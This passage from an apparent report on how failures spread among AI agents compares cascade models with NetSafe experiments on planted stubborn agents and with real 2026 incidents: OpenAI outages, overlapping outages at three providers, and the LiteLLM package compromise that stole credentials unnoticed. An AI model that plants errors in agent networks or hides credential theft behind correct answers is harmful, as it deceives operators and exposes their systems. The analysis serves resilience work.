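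The earlier test of the complete-graph formula has the same weakness. The formula predicts that 14% to 25% of answers about facts will be wrong, which is a fairly narrow range, but its predicted chance that all five ordinary agents end up wrong on the same question ranges from 0.03% to 21%. An operator who relies on a majority vote needs to know whether the true chance is near the low or high end of that range, and can't work that out from the average accuracy of 80.4%.

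The data to settle it may already exist. *NetSafe* ran 153 factual statements three times in each network, giving 459 runs per network in which to count the agents that were wrong at the end. It also varied the number of stubborn agents from zero to five on maths problems, so the first exchange in the complete graph would give an estimate of F at every load from 0 to 1. With those estimates, the formula would predict a full distribution for the maths runs to compare with the counts.

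These three sets of experiments are also limited to small teams, the largest of which had ten agents. De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of 50, but every agent saw all the others' opinions, so the results can't show how a star of that size would behave. In *NetSafe*, adding ordinary agents around one stubborn hub didn't steadily reduce its influence. Accuracy on facts was 66.8% with five ordinary agents, 74.9% with seven and 71.1% with nine.

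## What outages and compromises of shared AI services show

Experiments with planted errors test how failures spread through messages between agents. The best evidence about shared dependencies comes from real incidents, because companies often publish what went wrong, when, and which products stopped working. OpenAI explained enough about its 2026 outages for several of them to be compared with the cascade models.

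### Two outages with a hub

On 23 July 2026, a company that supplies OpenAI's network infrastructure was doing routine maintenance. According to OpenAI (2026), the supplier's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to extra devices and removed routes that traffic needed. Requests between OpenAI's services began to fail at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. The supplier had undone the change by 11:26 a.m., but then its automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to make a service unavailable) switched on in more regions and dropped traffic there. All services had recovered by 2:26 p.m.

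The errors affected ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. The University of Colorado warned its users about failed requests in a notice titled *Service Restored* (2026) and advised them to wait a few minutes and try again.

The one-way star fits this outage if it has an extra level, with the infrastructure supplier above OpenAI and OpenAI above its customers. A customer with a second model provider would need to know whether that provider used the same network.

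Two days later, OpenAI caused an outage itself. It explained that a configuration update didn't match the version of an internal service already in use, so the service could no longer fetch essential user data. Sign-in and other functions failed in ChatGPT, the API and Codex from 1:59 to 2:50 a.m. Engineers removed the update, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated process put it back, and the errors returned from 4:24 to 4:58 a.m.

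The star formula can represent this common-cause failure with the internal service as the hub. But in the formula a failed node never recovers, while these products failed, recovered and failed again within three hours. Treating the two failures as separate draws wouldn't work either, because the same update caused both.

### Outages that miss most agents

The star formula also treats a provider as either working or failed, but many outages stop only part of a provider's service. OpenAI published explanations of at least six outages in July 2026.

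| July 2026 | Length | What failed | API requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 40 minutes | ChatGPT on the web | No failure reported |
| 19 | 57 minutes | ChatGPT and some Codex requests | No failure reported |
| 21 | 22 and 10 minutes | New logins | Not directly affected |
| 23 | 6 hours 42 minutes, with a partial recovery | ChatGPT, Codex, files | Some failed |
| 25 | 51 and 34 minutes | ChatGPT, Codex, sign-in | Some failed |
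| 30 | 87 minutes | Some ChatGPT conversations | Not affected |

Only two of the six incidents clearly disrupted API requests, which other companies' agents need. On 21 July, people who were already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, and OpenAI noted that the models kept running. On 30 July, some ChatGPT conversations needed more processing than was available, but OpenAI reported no effect on the public API. Counting all six as failures of the hub would overstate the risk to API-based agents by a factor of three.

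One fault can also affect products in different ways. On the night of 2 June, a configuration change made an internal service keep opening connections to a shared backend until it used up capacity that other services needed. OpenAI reported that API responses took longer to start, ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, and Codex rejected requests with a "too many requests" error. The Codex problem lasted about 50 minutes and the others up to two and a quarter hours.

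A slow response may not affect an agent working overnight but may make one that gives up after ten seconds fail. The misleading error code is harder to handle, because software that receives it usually waits and tries again, as if the customer had reached a usage limit. Whether these agents count as failed depends on how long the analyst allows them to wait.

OpenAI attributed these outages to maintenance, configuration and capacity problems. Nothing in its explanations suggests that one customer's agent brought down another's.

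### Load transfer inside one provider

On 19 July, maintenance by a cloud company took one copy of a database offline. The database supported OpenAI's internal identity service, and the copies left in that region couldn't handle the full workload. OpenAI described what followed:

- Database requests slowed down or failed.
- The failures made caches (stores of recently used data) less effective, so dependent services had more work to do.
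- Automatic systems didn't move enough traffic out of the region.
- Protective controls began rejecting requests to prevent further overload.

Engineers then sent traffic to other regions by hand, and service recovered by 8:05 a.m.

This is load transfer, in which the work of a failed part moves to the parts still running and may overload them too. The fibre bundle model describes the same process but would have predicted a worse outcome here, because its total load never shrinks, whereas OpenAI could reject some requests and send others to regions with spare capacity.

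Load can also concentrate without any initial breakdown. On 14 July, a routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too little of the available capacity, according to OpenAI, and the overload lasted until engineers reversed the change.

### When users move to another provider

The same thing could happen between companies. When one provider stops, some users open a rival's chatbot, and some software switches to a rival's API automatically. Suppose m providers have equal demand, one fails, and all its users spread evenly over the others. Each survivor's load rises from 1 to m/(m − 1), so each needs spare capacity of at least

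1/(m − 1).

If three providers carry equal loads and the survivors split a failed provider's load evenly, each needs 50% spare capacity to survive one failure. If each has only 40%, one failure overloads the other two. If one of them then shuts down completely, the last provider faces three times its normal load. The fibre bundle formula gives the same loads for a complete graph of three nodes. Five providers would each need 25% spare capacity to survive one failure and 67% to survive two.

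Providers need less spare capacity if many users can't or don't switch. If only a share s of the failed provider's demand moves, the spare capacity needed is s/(m − 1). With three providers, 40% spare capacity is enough if no more than 80% of that demand moves, and 15% is enough if only 30% moves.

Providers also differ in size. If a provider with 60% of all demand fails and its users move to the other providers in proportion to each one's size, the load on each remaining provider rises by 150%. If a provider with 10% fails, the load rises by only 11%. A small provider's outage may therefore have little effect on a large one, while the effect in the other direction could be severe.

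Automatic switching protects a company that installs it but increases s for everyone. In the earlier example with two providers that each fail 1% of the time, an agent that could use either one lost access to both 0.01% of the time. Suppose instead that the providers are the same size, every customer switches automatically, and neither provider can carry twice its normal load. If an overloaded provider stops completely, a failure at either one stops both, and customers lose access to both 1.99% of the time, about twice the 1% risk of staying with one provider. The 19 July outage suggests that a real provider would reject part of the demand and serve the rest, so the true figure should be lower.

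Retries make an overload worse. Suppose a surviving provider can handle 1.4 times its normal demand and receives 1.5 times, so it must turn away about 7% of requests. If software retries each failed request up to three times, and every attempt is equally likely to fail, the number of attempts climbs to about 2.8 times normal demand, or twice what the provider can handle. The provider would still complete 93% of requests if rejecting attempts used no capacity, but rejecting them does use capacity, so it completes fewer.

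On 20 April, a temporary fault exposed a lack of spare capacity in the service that authorises ChatGPT requests, and OpenAI found that its own retry, caching and routing behaviour amplified the overload. The disruption lasted from 7:18 to 9:00 a.m. and was worst in South America, India and Europe. Retries let the leaves of a star add load to the hub, an effect that the one-way star model omits. Agents may add more of this load than people do because they can retry within seconds and don't tire of retrying, but OpenAI didn't say how much of the traffic came from customers' agents.

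A clear case of one AI provider's outage overloading another is hard to find. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes the closest example, a morning when Claude's website, mobile app and coding tools returned errors. In the days before, a boycott movement called QuitGPT had encouraged people to leave ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement to deploy its models in US defence networks. Claude had risen to the top of app store rankings, and Tom's Guide suggested that the influx of users might help explain the outage.

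The boycott shows that users move between providers in large numbers. But ChatGPT hadn't failed, and the users arrived over several days, which gives a provider some time to add capacity. After an outage, they could arrive within minutes.

### Three providers down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had outages at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but rarely hit all three services at once. The times in the table come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, converted to Pacific time.

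| Provider | Errors began | Errors ended | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | about 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

Some Gemini users complained of problems too, but Google hadn't acknowledged an incident, and CircleID found none in Google's record of cloud outages for that day.

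Claude failed first, so load transferred by users leaving Grok or ChatGPT can't have started its outage. An automatically generated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions "Overloaded" errors at Anthropic, but losing capacity can also overload a provider, even without extra users.

ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, the order expected if load had shifted from Claude to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT failed because of a routing error, not an overload, and OpenAI had apparently handled any extra users for more than an hour before that. Displaced users might have contributed to OpenAI's later errors. Xinhua reports that OpenAI resolved those errors but doesn't give their cause.

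At least two of the three may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that use its computing capacity. If Anthropic was relying on the Memphis centre that morning, the centre was a hub that both Claude and Grok depended on. Anthropic didn't name any outside supplier. Its errors began about seven minutes before Grok's, but two companies can easily record the same fault a few minutes apart. CircleID reports that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had announced no major incidents at the time, which makes a failure at one of them less likely.

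The three outages may also have been partly a coincidence. How likely that is depends on how often each provider fails, and the published figures vary enormously with the definition. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) counts between 22 and 40 incidents a month at OpenAI from April to October 2026. At least one incident was open for about a third of all those hours. (Pingoru's total of 292 incidents doesn't match its monthly counts, which add up to 227, so the figures are rough.)

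Most of these incidents were much less severe than a full outage. Pingoru counts 448 hours in July with an incident open, but the six July outages that OpenAI explained lasted about 12 hours in total and affected only some users.

Suppose Claude and Grok are both having trouble for about three and a half hours. If OpenAI's incidents occur at random at September's rate, the chance that OpenAI has an incident of some kind open during that time is about one in three. If only outages like July's six count, the chance is about 4%. A minor ChatGPT problem on the same morning would therefore have been unremarkable. An outage of the size that made the news was a less likely coincidence, but still a plausible one. This calculation takes the overlap between Claude and Grok as given, though that overlap also needs explaining.

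The earlier example used "fails" loosely when it gave a provider a 1% chance of failing in a given week. In the same figures, OpenAI had at least one explained outage in each of the last three weeks of July, so 1% is far too low if brief, partial outages count as failures. It could still be about right for an outage that stops 95% of agents.

Outages at companies that share no equipment may still overlap more often than chance would suggest. Of the nine OpenAI outages described here, five began between 6 and 8 a.m. Pacific time, when both Europe and the East Coast of the United States are at work. Claude's errors on 3 September began in the same two hours. Heavy demand may therefore be a coupling factor between providers. If every provider's outages fell within the same eight hours of the day, any two providers would be down together three times as often as if their outages were spread evenly.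 Nine outages are too few to establish the pattern, and two of the five began with maintenance.

Studies of what causes outages give some reason to expect providers to fail together. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model. Two rival providers can easily rent the same infrastructure, but a mistake in configuring one company's model shouldn't affect another's. A forecast of joint outages would need incident histories from several providers that use the same definition of failure and separate these causes.

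CircleID points out that when an operator's backup plan is to switch providers, separate failures in the same few hours do much the same harm as a shared one. The difference matters for preventing the next outage, because moving to a provider with its own infrastructure helps against a common cause but not against overload from displaced users.

### A compromised library

LiteLLM is a software library for calling hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which contained code designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner used in the library's release process. LiteLLM's developers suspected that credentials stolen in an earlier compromise of Trivy gave the attacker access to their publishing system.

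Accounts differ on how long the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, before the public package index PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's later *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) adds that the packages had been deleted by 16:00. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed its software up to that time to check whether they were affected. If developers installed it at a steady rate, three hours would have exposed about four and a half times as many systems as 40 minutes.

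None of these accounts gives the number of systems affected, but LiteLLM explains which ones were at risk. An installation was exposed if it fetched the library during the attack without specifying a safe version. Agent frameworks and other tools can install LiteLLM automatically, so some developers may have been exposed without knowing they used it. Systems with an older version already installed were not affected, nor were LiteLLM's cloud service and its official container image, which uses fixed versions.

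These events fit a one-way tree that runs from Trivy to LiteLLM, then to the frameworks that include LiteLLM and the agents built on those frameworks. Whether a leaf failed depended on a setting and on when the software was installed, not on how many of its neighbours had failed. The settings probably weren't independent, because everyone who uses the same framework gets the same installation rules.

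The theft also doesn't fit a model in which a failed agent stops working. An agent could keep giving correct answers while the malicious code copied its credentials, so an operator watching for outages or wrong answers would miss the theft. Stolen credentials can then give an attacker access to other systems, as apparently happened when the compromise spread from Trivy to LiteLLM. That was contagion between software projects rather than agents. LiteLLM told affected users to replace all their credentials, but its account doesn't establish whether the attacker used any of them to reach other agents.

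Companies install a library like LiteLLM partly to avoid depending on one model provider, but the library then becomes a shared dependency itself. Suppose an agent can use either of the two providers in the earlier example but sends every request through one gateway, which fails 0.1% of the time. The agent then loses access to all its models about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% without the gateway. This is still much better than relying on one provider, but the gateway now causes nearly all the remaining outages.
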